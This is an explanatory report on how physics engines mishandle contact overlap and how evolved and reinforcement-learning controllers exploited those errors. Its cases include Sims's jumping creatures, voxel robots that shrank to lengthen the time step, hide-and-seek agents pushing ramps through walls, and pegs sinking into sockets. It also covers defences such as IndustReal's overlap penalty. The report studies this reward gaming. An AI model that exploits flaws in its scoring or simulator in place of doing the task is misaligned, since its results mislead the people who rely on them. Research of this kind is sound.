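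ODE's method is stable at any step length, but it loses energy. In ODE's terms, the undamped 22,500 N/m spring from the earlier example has an ERP of 1 and a CFM of 0.0044 at a step of 0.01 s. With these values, the block that starts 5 mm above the surface leaves at 0.33 m/s, with 11% of its energy. An ideal spring would return all of it. An unanswered question in ODE's manual seems to describe the same kind of loss. A user set the bounce parameter to 1 and removed gravity and friction, but a box moving between four walls lost all its energy after four or five bounces.

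ODE computes constraint forces implicitly, which removes energy, but it handles user-supplied forces explicitly, which adds energy. If a researcher wrote a penalty spring by hand and applied it as an external force, ODE would handle it explicitly, even though the engine's own contacts are damped.

Implicit integration also does not stop an existing overlap from releasing energy. If the 1 kg block starts at rest 10 mm inside the 22,500 N/m spring, the implicit version pushes it out at 0.69 m/s, giving it 0.24 J of kinetic energy that it never had before.

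Bullet, an engine from computer graphics that roboticists also use, computes contact forces iteratively and may reach its iteration limit before finding the exact solution. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* explains that Bullet then uses Baumgarte stabilisation, in the form of a linear spring and damper, to enforce the contact. Position correction therefore has to correct errors from the unfinished solution as well as from late detection.

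### Moving a body without giving it speed

An engine can avoid most of the spurious speed by using one velocity to move the body out of the overlap and keeping another for the next step. Bullet calls this a split impulse. In *Change in GIMPACT support*, a thread on Bullet's forum, the user peltonen explained that overlapping objects can fly apart without split impulse, but with it they keep none of the momentum from the spring that separated them.

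PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, does something similar. It matters for learned controllers because Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, two simulators for large-scale robot training, are built on it, according to *ComFree-Sim* (2026). *ComFree-Sim* lists the MJX and MJWarp simulators as built on MuJoCo, and notes that ODE, Bullet and PhysX began mainly as engines for animation and games, where motion had to look plausible.

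NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* explains that PhysX solves contacts in repeated passes, by default four position iterations and then one velocity iteration. The position iterations include the overlap in the required velocity, as ODE does, and PhysX moves the bodies using the result. The velocity iterations leave out the overlap and produce the velocity that each body carries into the next step. A body's reported velocity therefore may not match the distance it has just moved.

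An ideal split impulse with a 20% correction would lift the block that is 50 mm inside the floor by 10 mm in one step and leave it with no upward speed. The block would still gain about 0.1 J of potential energy in that step and 0.49 J over the whole correction, because splitting the impulse removes only the kinetic energy. A body that could repeatedly get into the floor without losing that height would still gain energy each time.

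PhysX also offers a solver that divides each step into substeps, one per position iteration, and updates the positions after each. This keeps overlaps small, so NVIDIA says the solver often works well enough without velocity iterations unless the scene starts with large geometric errors, though it recommends one velocity iteration by default. A controller that creates deep overlaps during a run can reintroduce such errors.

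### Limits on the separating speed

Engines can also limit how fast a correction pushes bodies apart. According to NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide*, overlapping objects can explode because PhysX tries to resolve the penetration in a single step, which can require a large velocity. Removing the whole 50 mm overlap in 1/60 s takes 3 m/s, enough for the body to rise 46 cm. Objects can also explode when a user sharply shortens the time step of a running simulation, because the engine then divides an overlap from the longer step by a much shorter time. NVIDIA advises users to cap the depenetration velocity and says that more velocity iterations can reduce the energy the correction injected.

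The Unity game engine's documentation page *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity* warns that a very high cap on separation speed can cause instability, while a very low one may fail to separate the bodies. ODE has a cap too, but it is infinite by default. Users can also give ODE's shapes a thin surface layer that contacts may sink into before coming to rest, which reduces jitter from contacts that repeatedly break and re-form.

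Robot-learning software lets its users change the PhysX setting. Isaac Orbit's *Source code for omni.isaac.orbit.sim.schemas.schemas_cfg* defines it as the maximum depenetration velocity "permitted to be introduced by the solver", in metres per second. One user's question on NVIDIA's forum, *In Isaac Lab, the velocity action control of the TurtleBot3 Burger's wheels*, includes a small robot's configuration, which sets the cap to 1 m/s and the number of velocity iterations to zero. With no velocity iterations to remove the speed added by the correction, the cap is probably the main remaining protection against spurious bounce. A body that kept the full 1 m/s would rise about 5 cm. This is only one configuration, and the user was asking about wheel control, not contact.

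With a cap on speed, the energy still depends on mass. At 1 m/s, a 1 kg foot has 0.5 J of kinetic energy and a 20 kg robot has 10 J.

Rapier, an engine for games and animation, combines the cap with an equivalent of split impulse. According to Rapier's *Integration parameters*, the cap defaults to 3 m/s for a simulation measured in metres. After computing the corrective push, the solver runs a stabilisation iteration without it, so that the added energy doesn't remain in the simulation. Rapier also starts computing contacts when bodies are still 2 cm apart, so that the solver can stop them at the surface. Its geometric tolerance is 5 mm.

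### Softness as a frequency

The effect of a given stiffness depends on the body's mass, so Catto recommends specifying a frequency and a damping ratio instead. The engine already has the effective mass, which is the mass the contact has to accelerate, including the resistance to rotation. It can use these three numbers to calculate the stiffness and damping, and from those the ERP and CFM for each contact.

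Rapier sets contact softness this way, using a natural frequency in hertz and a damping ratio. Lower frequencies allow deeper overlaps, and very high ones can cause jitter. MuJoCo's solref does the same with a time constant instead of a frequency.

PhysX has a comparable option for compliant contacts, which users switch on by entering a negative restitution. In its mass-independent form, the stiffness is (2π / time constant)². Here "time constant" means the period of a full oscillation, unlike in MuJoCo. At critical damping, a value of 0.02 s in PhysX gives a spring about 39 times as stiff as the same value in MuJoCo.

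PhysX does not remove a compliant contact's spring term in the velocity iterations, because the contact is supposed to push back, so the body keeps the speed the spring produces. NVIDIA notes that compliant contacts work best when the number and position of the contact points change little between steps, which may not be the case with complex meshes.

Some newer simulators adopt MuJoCo's convention. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes a soft solver that follows solref and solimp, with a default lower limit of 0.01 s on the time constant. The previous section's findings on resting depth and rebound should largely apply to Genesis World, and to Newton models that run through MuJoCo, although different defaults and limits will change the numbers.

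### Three sources of unintended force

A simulated contact may push a body harder than the real surface would because the contact is too soft and stores elastic energy as the body presses into it. A block that lands with 0.5 J on an undamped spring gets all 0.5 J back, whereas a real floor might return a tenth of that. The simulation creates no energy in this case, and shortening the time step does not help because the fault lies in the stiffness and damping. MuJoCo's contacts complicate this case because their force depends on the load and they can return more energy than they absorbed.

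Numerical integration can create energy even if the stiffness and damping match the real material. The undamped block that left at 1.25 m/s had 0.5 J of kinetic energy before contact and 0.78 J after. This error depends on how stiff the spring is relative to the step length and on when during a step the body crosses the surface, and it shrinks quickly as the step gets shorter. With implicit integration, the same spring loses energy instead.

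The remaining source of added energy is the correction of overlaps that took no work to create. A foot pressing into a spring does work on it, which the spring stores as energy and can return. When a simulation starts with two bodies already overlapping, no such work has been done. NVIDIA describes another case, in which a kinematic body, which follows a script and can't be pushed back, squeezes an ordinary body deep into a wall. The solver then pushes the ordinary body out and supplies the energy itself. The *Simulation Stability Checklist* for DART, another robotics engine, lists energy injected by contacts and constraints as one cause of slow drift.

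Shorter steps make deep overlaps from fast motion rarer, but they do not make an existing overlap harmless. A spring stores ½kδ² of energy at depth δ regardless of step length. A solver that removes a fixed fraction of the overlap per step must separate the bodies twice as fast when the step is half as long, unless it caps that speed or uses a split impulse.

In a fast landing, overlap that forms without resistance is hard to distinguish from integration error. The block that started at the surface travelled 10 mm into the floor before any force acted on it. At that depth the spring held 1.1 J, none of which had come from the block's kinetic energy, and the block left with 0.28 J more than it had on arrival.

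## How have evolved and trained controllers turned contact errors into propulsion?

Controllers find contact errors by accident. Early in training, a controller moves almost at random, and eventually a limb hits the floor fast or at an odd angle and sinks in deeper than usual. If the resulting push carries the body farther or higher, the search algorithm makes that movement more likely.

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, typically bred 300 at a time, kept the best fifth and gave the fittest the most offspring. A movement that benefited from a spurious bounce could therefore spread through a population within a few generations. In reinforcement learning, a widely used algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares the reward that follows an action with a prediction of that reward, and makes the action more probable if the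 reward is higher than predicted.

Rare simulator errors turn up because the search makes so many attempts. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 and ran populations of 300 for up to 100 generations. With trials of ten simulated seconds and time steps of 0.05 s, a full run takes about six million steps. An error that random movement triggers once in a million steps would occur about six times. Reinforcement learning can use far more simulation. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the agents needed 31.7 billion frames to reach the fourth of six successive strategies. At one occurrence per million frames, the same error would appear about 32,000 times.

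A jumping creature scored on its greatest height needs only one good push, but a walking creature does better if the push repeats. A periodic gait can repeat it, because a foot that meets the floor at the same speed and the same point in the time step on every stride gains the same surplus energy each time. In the earlier penalty-spring example, a 1 kg block left the floor with 0.28 J more than it had on arrival. A hopping body that gained and spent this surplus on every landing would hop about 3.6 times a second and collect about 10 J in ten seconds, enough to drag 1 kg about 2 m across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5.

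The scoring rule can encourage this repetition. In simulated water, Taylor and Massey's populations often got stuck with creatures that made one strong push and then coasted to a halt. Sims had dealt with the same problem by giving more weight to speed late in the trial. That weighting also favours a contact exploit that works on every stride over one that works only once.

Friction can turn the extra push into forward motion. On a flat floor the contact normal points straight up, so an excessive normal force alone adds height but no forward speed. But a bouncing body presses hard on the floor at one moment and hardly at all the next. If its limbs sweep backward while the load is high and forward while the load is low, friction carries the body forward, much as a vibrating phone creeps across a table.

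### Sims's jumping creatures

Sims built his creatures from connected blocks and evolved their bodies together with the neural networks that drove their joints. He tested each creature on a task such as swimming, walking or jumping and bred from the most successful (Sims, 1994, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*). His purpose-built simulator handled fast collisions with impulses and slow ones with penalty springs.

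When Sims selected for jumping, the creatures evolved to exploit a bug in the collision code. Lehman, Clune and colleagues report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that a creature could trigger an error by bringing the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, and the error threw it into the air. Sims is one of the paper's many authors, so the account is first-hand, though it appeared 24 years after the experiments. The video on Sims's page also includes outtakes of unexpected cheating.

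The force in this case acted between two parts of the same body, which makes the launch harder to explain than a bounce off the floor. Such forces should be equal and opposite, so they can't lift the creature's centre of mass on their own. The collision may have driven one part against the ground hard enough to launch the creature, or the bug may have produced unequal forces, which would create momentum from nothing. Sims's simulator did have a bug in how it conserved momentum at some point. Creatures in other runs exploited it by growing paddle-like limbs and hitting themselves to move.

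Collision geometry is also least reliable at corners, so the code may have computed the wrong contact normal or depth. The jumpers therefore show that evolution can turn a contact error into height, but the error may not have been too strong a force pushing overlapping bodies apart.

Sims patched the bug, and the creatures went on to evolve realistic ways of moving. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the patch, but the simulator that Sims eventually published had several safeguards against overlap. It shortened a time step if a new penetration exceeded a tolerance. Before each trial, it also pushed intersecting body parts apart and discarded creatures whose parts stayed intersected, because a creature that starts with overlapping parts can release energy it never supplied. The published design still let connected parts overlap near their joints so that the blocks could bend freely.

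In an early version of Sims's simulator, some swimming creatures reached impossible speeds without touching anything by twitching small body parts very fast. The simple Euler integration accumulated errors during fast motion, and these errors supplied free energy. When Sims rewarded speed over ground, other creatures grew tall and fell over, which exploited no fault in the physics. An odd or very fast gait is therefore weak evidence of a contact error unless someone traces the force behind it.

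### The same experiment in a commercial engine

Taylor and Massey replaced Sims's simulator with MathEngine, a commercial physics engine. It computed contacts and joints with a constraint solver and Baumgarte stabilisation, the position correction that ODE also uses. At their time step of 0.05 s, a limb moving at 1 m/s can sink 5 cm into the floor before the engine responds.

Some creatures rewarded for moving evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve, despite limits on joint forces. Numerical errors built up until the solver failed to converge and the integrator produced wrong velocities. The creature "exploded", with its parts flying off in random directions. Because creatures were scored on distance, an explosion that threw most of the body one way could have earned a high score.

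Taylor and Massey filtered out these creatures without changing the physics. MathEngine issued warnings when a simulation was close to failing, so they stopped the trial of any creature whose warning count exceeded a threshold. They also stopped trials in which body parts reached implausible speeds. These checks kept the search from rewarding explosions, but they could miss smaller energy gains that triggered no warning.

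The explosions may have had little to do with contact. Many of these creatures swam in water with no floor, and the solver that handled contacts also handled their joints. Taylor and Massey later used Havok and a newer version of MathEngine. They concluded that every engine they tried was unstable in some situations and that evolution would almost inevitably find them.

The video game NERO evolved the controllers of robot soldiers while people played. Players placed walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them, but Lehman and colleagues report that the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. The developers traced the behavior to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and fixed it. The source of the upward force remains unclear in this case too. A correct contact with a vertical wall pushes sideways, so the lift must have come from friction,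 a wrong contact normal or something other than contact.

### Voxel robots that shrank to enlarge the time step

The clearest case of propulsion by overlap correction comes from Nick Cheney and colleagues, who evolved soft robots made of small cubes called voxels. Lehman and colleagues' paper, which Cheney co-wrote, describes what happened.

To save computation, the simulator set its time step according to the size of the robot. It used shorter steps for robots with many cells, which it estimated would be less stable, and longer steps for robots with few. Because evolution determined the robot's body, it also determined the time step, which the simulation's designer normally sets.

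The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which led to long simulation time steps. Their lowest cells could then pass into the ground between collision checks, and the engine applied an upward force to correct the overlap. This force added energy that the robots had not produced themselves, so they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

The penalty-spring example from the previous section shows why a longer time step can help a controller so much. The table uses the same 1 kg block, undamped 22,500 N/m spring and 1 m/s landing speed. In each row the block starts a step exactly at the surface, so it travels for one full step before the spring pushes back. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of Cheney's robots.

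| Time step | Depth at the first push | Leaving speed | Energy after contact, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 5 mm | 1.02 m/s | 1.05 times |
| 10 ms | 10 mm | 1.25 m/s | 1.56 times |
| 20 ms | 20 mm | 8 m/s | 64 times |

Doubling the time step from 5 to 10 ms turns a negligible gain into a useful one, and doubling it again to 20 ms launches the block more than 3 m into the air. Above about 13 ms, this spring would be unstable even if the block stayed attached to it. If the robots in a population lose cells one at a time, each loss can therefore bring a larger reward than the one before, until the simulation becomes too violent for the robots to travel at all.

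Cheney and colleagues made three repairs:

- They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot.
- They changed the time-step calculation to reduce penetration of the ground.

Changing the time-step calculation addresses the cause most directly, and the minimum size keeps evolution out of the range where the old calculation failed. Extra ground damping is less dependable on its own and works best with shorter time steps, because an explicitly computed damper can make a bounce much worse at a coarse time step, as it did in the previous section. Lehman and colleagues don't report how much each repair contributed.

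This is also the best-explained case. The account covers the overlap, the corrective force, the reason the overlap grew and the body change that caused it, but not the energy gained per bounce or the share of evolved robots that moved this way. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often evolution exploits contact.

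### Ramps in OpenAI's hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo simulation. At each step, hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, while seekers earned the opposite. Both teams could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each 240-step episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

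Seekers learned to drag ramps up to the hiders' shelters and climb in. Hiders then learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there, which broke no rule of physics. They also found a quicker way to get rid of a ramp. According to Packt Hub's list of captions from the project's blog post, hiders learned to "abuse contact physics" and remove ramps from the play area. Inverse reported that they pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such anecdotes, that the ramp went through at a corner of the play area.

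Removing a ramp has an advantage over locking it. Seekers later learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter, which they can't do with a ramp that is outside the walls.

MuJoCo's soft contacts would let a ramp sink into a wall, but probably not far enough at the default settings. By the resting-depth formula from the section on MuJoCo, a steady push would need to give the ramp an acceleration of about 2,500 m/s² to hold it 5 cm deep. Hitting the wall at about 6.8 m/s would also take it to that depth. Softer contact settings, thin walls or a geometric error where the two walls meet would make the exploit easier. Once the ramp has passed the middle of a thin wall, the shortest way out may be on the far side, in which case the contact force pushes it out of the play area instead of back in.

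The seekers could "launch themselves upward" by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to OpenAI's post of 17 September 2019, as reproduced by The Sociable. The agents could only push themselves horizontally and turn about the vertical axis, so the upward speed had to come from contact.

Some of that speed may have been legitimate, since a real ramp also turns a horizontal run into a climb. An agent that runs at 3 m/s and then stops pushing can rise at most 46 cm, but if it keeps pushing, its own force adds energy. OpenAI's post does not give the running speed, the launch height or the overlap between the ramp and the wall, so readers can't tell from it how much of the launch came from penetration and how much from the slope.

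OpenAI warns in its blog post that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. The paper also reports agents "exploiting inaccuracies of the physics simulations to their advantage". But neither ramp exploit is among the six strategies that Baker and colleagues tracked across their training runs, so their results don't show how common these exploits were.

The best-known trick from the project, riding on a box, has a different cause. Baker and colleagues explain that an agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it stood on the ground. So an agent that grabbed the box under its feet and pushed itself forward also moved the box. A more accurate contact model would not prevent this, but limiting the force an agent can apply when it has no footing would.

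The documented repairs changed the environment or the score, not the contact model. In early versions without boundaries, hiders ran away forever behind a movable wall. Dharna and colleagues report that the team responded by adding walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. The team's paper gives the penalty as −10 for agents, but not ramps, that went too far outside an 18 m square. In a simpler version with a single room, agents also lost reward for taking objects outside, which would discourage hiders from pushing ramps through the walls. That penalty would not stop seekers from launching themselves, because the seeker and ramp can both stay inside. Baker and colleagues left preventing unwanted exploits to future research.

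### Flying humanoids and quadrupeds in PyBullet

Several users of PyBullet, the Python interface to the Bullet engine, have reported bodies that fly. In *The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, a thread on the engine's forum, tingxfan described a humanoid trained with PPO and a curiosity reward, which encourages a controller to reach unfamiliar states. Flight would count as unfamiliar, so the controller could learn to fly even if flying didn't help it walk.

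Two other users replied with similar problems. One, francevezzi, was training a quadruped to jump, and it had apparently learned to use its actuators to overcome gravity. The other, LocknutBushing, described a robot that flew into the air whenever it began to fall over, but did not mention training.

Contact with the ground could explain a single high leap but not sustained flight. Once the surfaces separate, the contact force ends and gravity should determine the path of the centre of mass, whatever the joints do. Motors, joint limits and collisions between body parts all act in equal and opposite pairs, so in a correct simulation they can't keep a body in the air. A robot that stays up must be getting momentum from an error elsewhere in the calculation.

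LocknutBushing's report fits a contact error best, because a falling robot hits the floor in unusual poses and may sink deeply into it. The quadruped seemed to use its actuators, which suggests a joint error more than a contact error. Erwin Coumans, the forum's administrator, listed joint limits, excessive forces or torques and too large a time step as possible causes. He did not mention contact, though he allowed for other causes.

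Coumans advised users to reduce the torques and shorten the time step. Both changes would reduce errors at joints as well as contacts, so a successful fix would not show where the error came from. None of the users posted measurements of force, energy or penetration depth. It is therefore unconfirmed that the reports describe contact exploits.

### Locomotion tasks in MuJoCo

MuJoCo's walking and running tasks are standard tests for reinforcement learning, but examples of strange gaits are easier to find than measurements of the forces behind them. Dharna and colleagues describe a humanoid that moved quickly with its feet off the ground almost all the time. The researchers had asked their algorithm for many different gaits and removed the rule that ends a trial when the torso drops too low. The humanoid fell over at once and glided along the floor using its hips, with its torso and hands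 in the air. A body can slide this way without a contact error, and nobody traced the movement to one.

In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a researcher recalls over-optimising traditional MuJoCo environments by tuning a learning algorithm's settings. The article describes over-optimisation as an optimiser finding "bugs or lapses" in its training context. These can be in the reward or the task as well as the physics, so the example doesn't show that soft contact was at fault.

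No study found so far isolates solref or solimp as the cause of a learned gait. A limited search for measured contact exploits from 2025 and 2026 also found none. This is weak evidence that no such study exists, but even the August 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues uses hide-and-seek as its example of abused contact physics in MuJoCo.

A contact exploit in a MuJoCo gait might be hard to notice. In the earlier example of a changing load, the contact under a 1 kg foot returned 0.12 J more than it absorbed. If the leg extends by 10 cm while pressing with 180 N, it does 18 J of work, so the surplus is less than 1% of what the motor supplies. Raising the impedance from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the surplus to about 0.7 J, or 4%. A viewer would probably not see a difference this small in a video, but an algorithm that compares scores over millions of strides could still learn to exploit it.

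## How do controllers use penetration to hold, insert or stay stable?

Penetration can help a controller even when the contact doesn't launch anything. A peg that sinks slightly into the walls of a hole can go in at an angle that would jam a real peg. Fingers that have sunk into a cup may carry it without a proper grip, and a robot whose limbs pass into each other can reach postures that a real robot could not. Researchers have studied insertion far more closely than gripping or overlap between limbs.

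### How overlap widens a hole

A real peg that tilts in its hole touches the wall near the rim on one side and near the peg's tip on the other. Friction at both points resists the push. Beyond a certain tilt, the peg wedges, meaning that pushing harder only increases the friction.

If the peg can sink into the wall at both contact points, the hole is in effect wider. A peg that is 20 mm deep in a hole with 0.5 mm of clearance across the diameter can tilt by about 1.4° before both sides touch. If the simulator tolerates 1 mm of overlap at each point, the effective clearance is 2.5 mm and the peg can tilt by about 7°.

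Ordinary forces produce overlap on this scale. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 1 kg presses a peg sideways against a fixed wall with 20 N. With MuJoCo's default solref and an impedance of 0.95, a single contact point holds the peg 0.4 mm inside the wall, which is nearly the whole clearance.

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that in tight insertion or stacking, soft contact can let a simulated part slide into place where the real part would bind. It adds that reinforcement learning can favour controllers that exploit interpenetration, spurious impulses from numerical jitter, or contacts that stick when they should slide. The errors a search can find depend on the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and contact softness.

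*Physical AI* recommends an easy safeguard: replaying a sample of successful motions with a smaller time step, tighter tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discarding those that no longer succeed. It advises doing this before producing a large dataset, because an unnoticed artifact ends up in thousands of training examples. The scoring can also be at fault, since a success test that checks only depth will accept a plug that would not hold in a real fixture. However, the survey gives no case or citation for its warning about exploitation, so the warning is expert opinion rather than a report of an observed exploit.

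### IndustReal's penalty for overlapping parts

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a countermeasure into training and tested it. They trained a simulated robot arm in Isaac Gym to pick up, carry and insert parts, then ran the controllers on a real arm. The pegs measured 8 to 16 mm, and the holes had 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. The simulation ran at 120 steps per second, so a peg moving at 0.1 m/s travelled about 0.8 mm per step, more than the clearance.

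Standard training was good enough for picking and placing, but only about 12% of insertions succeeded. The team therefore added three methods:

- a reward based on the distance between the part's current shape and position and its target
- a curriculum that gradually removes the easiest starting positions
- a simulation-aware policy update (SAPU), which reduces the influence of training episodes in which the parts overlapped

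Tang and colleagues justify the third method by arguing that some overlap is unavoidable in contact-rich simulation, and that an agent can exploit inaccurate collision dynamics to gain reward, learning behaviour that is unlikely to work on a real robot. They cite earlier research by Fabio Muratore and colleagues for the claim about exploitation and do not demonstrate it themselves.

The paper's penetration check samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg, expresses them in the socket's frame of reference, and finds the closest point on the socket's surface to each one. If a sampled point lies inside the socket's material, its distance to that surface point is its penetration depth. The check returns the greatest depth, and the training code uses one such value per episode. The paper does not specify when the check runs. Its algorithm takes a single pair of positions, so if the check ran only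 at the end, a peg that cut through the rim and then came free would pass. The paper also describes the quantity inconsistently, as the maximum depth in the text and as the mean in a table of rewards.

The training code multiplies the episode's return, its total reward, by

weight = 1 − tanh(d / ε)

where d is the penetration depth and ε is a scale that the designer chooses. The weight is 1 without overlap, 0.54 at half the scale, 0.24 at the full scale and 0.04 at twice the scale. This discourages overlap only if returns are positive, because shrinking a negative return improves it. The main insertion reward is the negative logarithm of a distance, which is positive for distances below one unit.

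The team compared four ways of training the peg-insertion controller:

- The baseline ignored overlap.
- "Filter only" left out of the policy update the return of any episode with more than 1 mm of overlap, and used the rest unchanged.
- "Weight only" kept every episode and multiplied its return by the weight.
- "Filter and weight" left out episodes with more than 1 mm of overlap and weighted the rest.

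All four used the new reward and the curriculum. The team tested each controller in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They computed the success rate for overlap limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 mm, and with no limit.

The baseline, filter-only and weight-only controllers succeeded in at most 40% of trials, both at the strictest limit on overlap and with no limit. The controller trained with both methods succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials across all the limits, so its success hardly depended on the limit.

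### Did the baseline cheat?

The IndustReal baseline did badly both when every success counted and when the 0.5 mm limit on overlap applied. If it had learned to push pegs through walls, it would have succeeded often without the limit and rarely with it. The experiment therefore shows that discounting overlapping episodes improved learning, even by a measure that ignores overlap, but it doesn't show that a controller completed the task by exploiting penetration.

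The baseline may still have exploited overlap without completing the task. The reward at each step depends on how close the peg is to its target. A peg pressed a few millimetres into the solid rim beside the hole is closer to the target than one resting on the surface, so the baseline may earn more reward by pressing it there, although the peg will never go in. Tang and colleagues compare the variants by success rate, not by reward earned during overlap, so their results don't show whether this happened.

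Filtering out episodes with overlap left success at or below 40% when used alone. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that overlap produces erratic forces, which make an episode's return a poor guide to which actions were good. If that were the reason, the filter should have helped by giving the algorithm cleaner data.

The paper does not explain why the two methods work only in combination. Perhaps the filter alone gives full reward to overlaps just under 1 mm, which is about twice the clearance. Weighting alone may give so little reward to deep overlaps that the controller learns to stay away from the hole. Nobody has tested either explanation. The five seeds also appear to vary the test trials and not the training, so they do not show how much retraining each variant would change the result.

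On the real robot, the finished controllers fully inserted parts in 100 of 120 trials, including 46 of 60 with pegs. Wedging, which overlap can hide in simulation, caused almost all partial insertions. These trials did not compare the four variants, so they do not show how much the penetration check helped the controllers transfer.

### What later assembly projects kept

*AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024) extended this line of work to 100 two-part assemblies. They describe SAPU and say they primarily apply IndustReal's methods for moving from simulation to reality, but that statement is too general to show whether they trained with SAPU.

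They did remove overlap from the parts themselves. Most of the computer models in their starting dataset overlapped even when correctly assembled. With such parts, a controller can reach the goal only by penetrating the socket, and a filter like IndustReal's could discard its best episodes. The team placed each plug in its socket, measured the distance from every vertex of the plug's mesh to the socket's surface, and moved the vertices until the plug had 0.5 mm of clearance all round. Part-specific controllers then succeeded in 86.5% of 200 real-world trials over 20 assemblies.

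*SPARR* (2026) corrects simulation errors on the real robot by adding a second controller, trained on real parts, that adjusts the actions of a controller trained in simulation. The simulation-trained controllers solved its ten tasks, taken from AutoMate's collection, almost perfectly in simulation. Yet *SPARR* describes the usual real-world success of such controllers as moderate, for example up to 80%. Unrealistic overlap could account for part of that drop, but so could errors in friction or sensing.

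*InsertAnything* (2026) again trains controllers entirely in simulation. Its abstract describes a reward that coordinates alignment with insertion and a way of smoothing the force signal, but mentions no penetration check. One controller, trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg, succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it had not seen in training. A peg cannot sink into real walls as it can into simulated ones, so this controller cannot depend much on overlap, even if it used overlap during training.

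### Pegs in a simulator that forbids intersection

A more radical remedy is to make overlap impossible. *Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a robot simulator built on Incremental Potential Contact, a method that adds an energy term that rises steeply as two surfaces approach each other. While solving each time step, the method also checks the whole path of every proposed movement for collisions, so a body cannot jump through a wall.

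The team trained a controller to lower a gripped cylinder of 35 mm radius into a container of 40 mm inner radius, once in Midas and once in PyBullet. The controller observed the cylinder's position and chose the gripper's velocity in three directions. It earned reward for moving the cylinder downward inside the container and a large bonus for reaching the target depth, which was larger if it finished sooner. The reward did not penalise overlap.

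After about 20 rounds of training, the Midas controller succeeded in more than 90% of tests and the PyBullet controller in about 75%. The team gave each controller 10 more rounds, ran 200 tests and recorded the final position of each successfully inserted cylinder. A cylinder can be at most 5 mm off centre without penetrating the wall. All of the successfully inserted cylinders in Midas were within that limit, but 95% of those in PyBullet were outside it.

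Unlike in IndustReal, the controller here earned its success bonus while the bodies overlapped, but it is less certain whether it needed the overlap. A controller with no incentive to stay centred might habitually press against the wall and still succeed if the wall were solid. The team could have tested this by running the PyBullet controller in Midas, but they report no such trial. They also do not describe the collision shape PyBullet used for the container. Engines often replace hollow objects with simpler solid pieces, and if those pieces did not match the visible wall, some of the apparent overlap would be a modelling error.

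PyBullet's contacts did not make the task easier overall. The team repeated the training with a cylinder of 39 mm radius, which left 1 mm of room on each side. After 20 rounds, the Midas controller succeeded in 85% of 100 tests and the PyBullet controller in 2%.

A test without a trained controller suggests why. Chen and colleagues lowered beams 5, 9 and 9.9 mm wide into a 10 mm notch. All three fit in Midas, but only the 5 mm beam fit in PyBullet, which they attribute to PyBullet's fixed collision margin of 1 mm around its shapes. PyBullet can therefore let a cylinder sink into one wall and also keep a beam out of a gap that is wide enough for it.

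### Fingers inside the object

A gripper usually sinks into a soft-contact object that it squeezes. Suppose two fingers, each with an effective mass of 0.2 kg, squeeze a 0.2 kg object with 10 N per finger. With one contact point per finger, an impedance of 0.95 and MuJoCo's default solref, each finger settles about 2 mm deep. Some of this penetration may be realistic. *Physical AI* notes that a contact with calibrated softness can describe a rubber fingertip better than a rigid contact can.

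In a steady grip, the normal force is the 10 N that the motor supplies, however far the finger has sunk. Friction can be at most the friction coefficient times that force, so sinking deeper does not by itself strengthen the grip. Penetration helps when it changes the direction of the contact forces. A finger sunk into a handle or a rim may touch surfaces that face downward, and these can carry the object's weight directly. The contact may also push a finger out on the far side of a thin wall, as may have happened to the ramps in hide-and-seek.

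Chen and colleagues simulated a gripper picking up a cup with walls about 2 mm thick. In Bullet, one jaw went through the wall, and the cup stayed stuck to the gripper when the jaws opened. Midas carried the cup without overlap, even with ten times the gripping force. Both simulators ran the same motor commands and no learning was involved, so the test shows only that a controller could exploit this penetration. In that task the sticking was also a failure, because the gripper had to put the cup down.

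Learned controllers encounter similar faults. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 4,800 episodes from RoboLab, a set of robot tasks that runs on PhysX. Their software flagged an episode if the object touched only the fingers half a second after the gripper opened, and then moved at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. It flagged 179 episodes, or 3.7%. The team watched 20 of these, and in 10 the object stuck to the open gripper or passed through it. In one, a drill hung from a single finger beyond the edge of the table.

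The two controllers in the audit seem to have gained nothing from the fault. When the team excluded the flagged episodes, one controller's success rate rose from 28.1% to 29.2% and the other's from 8.8% to 9.1%, so both succeeded less often in the flagged episodes than in the rest. Zhou and colleagues have not traced the cause of the sticking, which may not be penetration.

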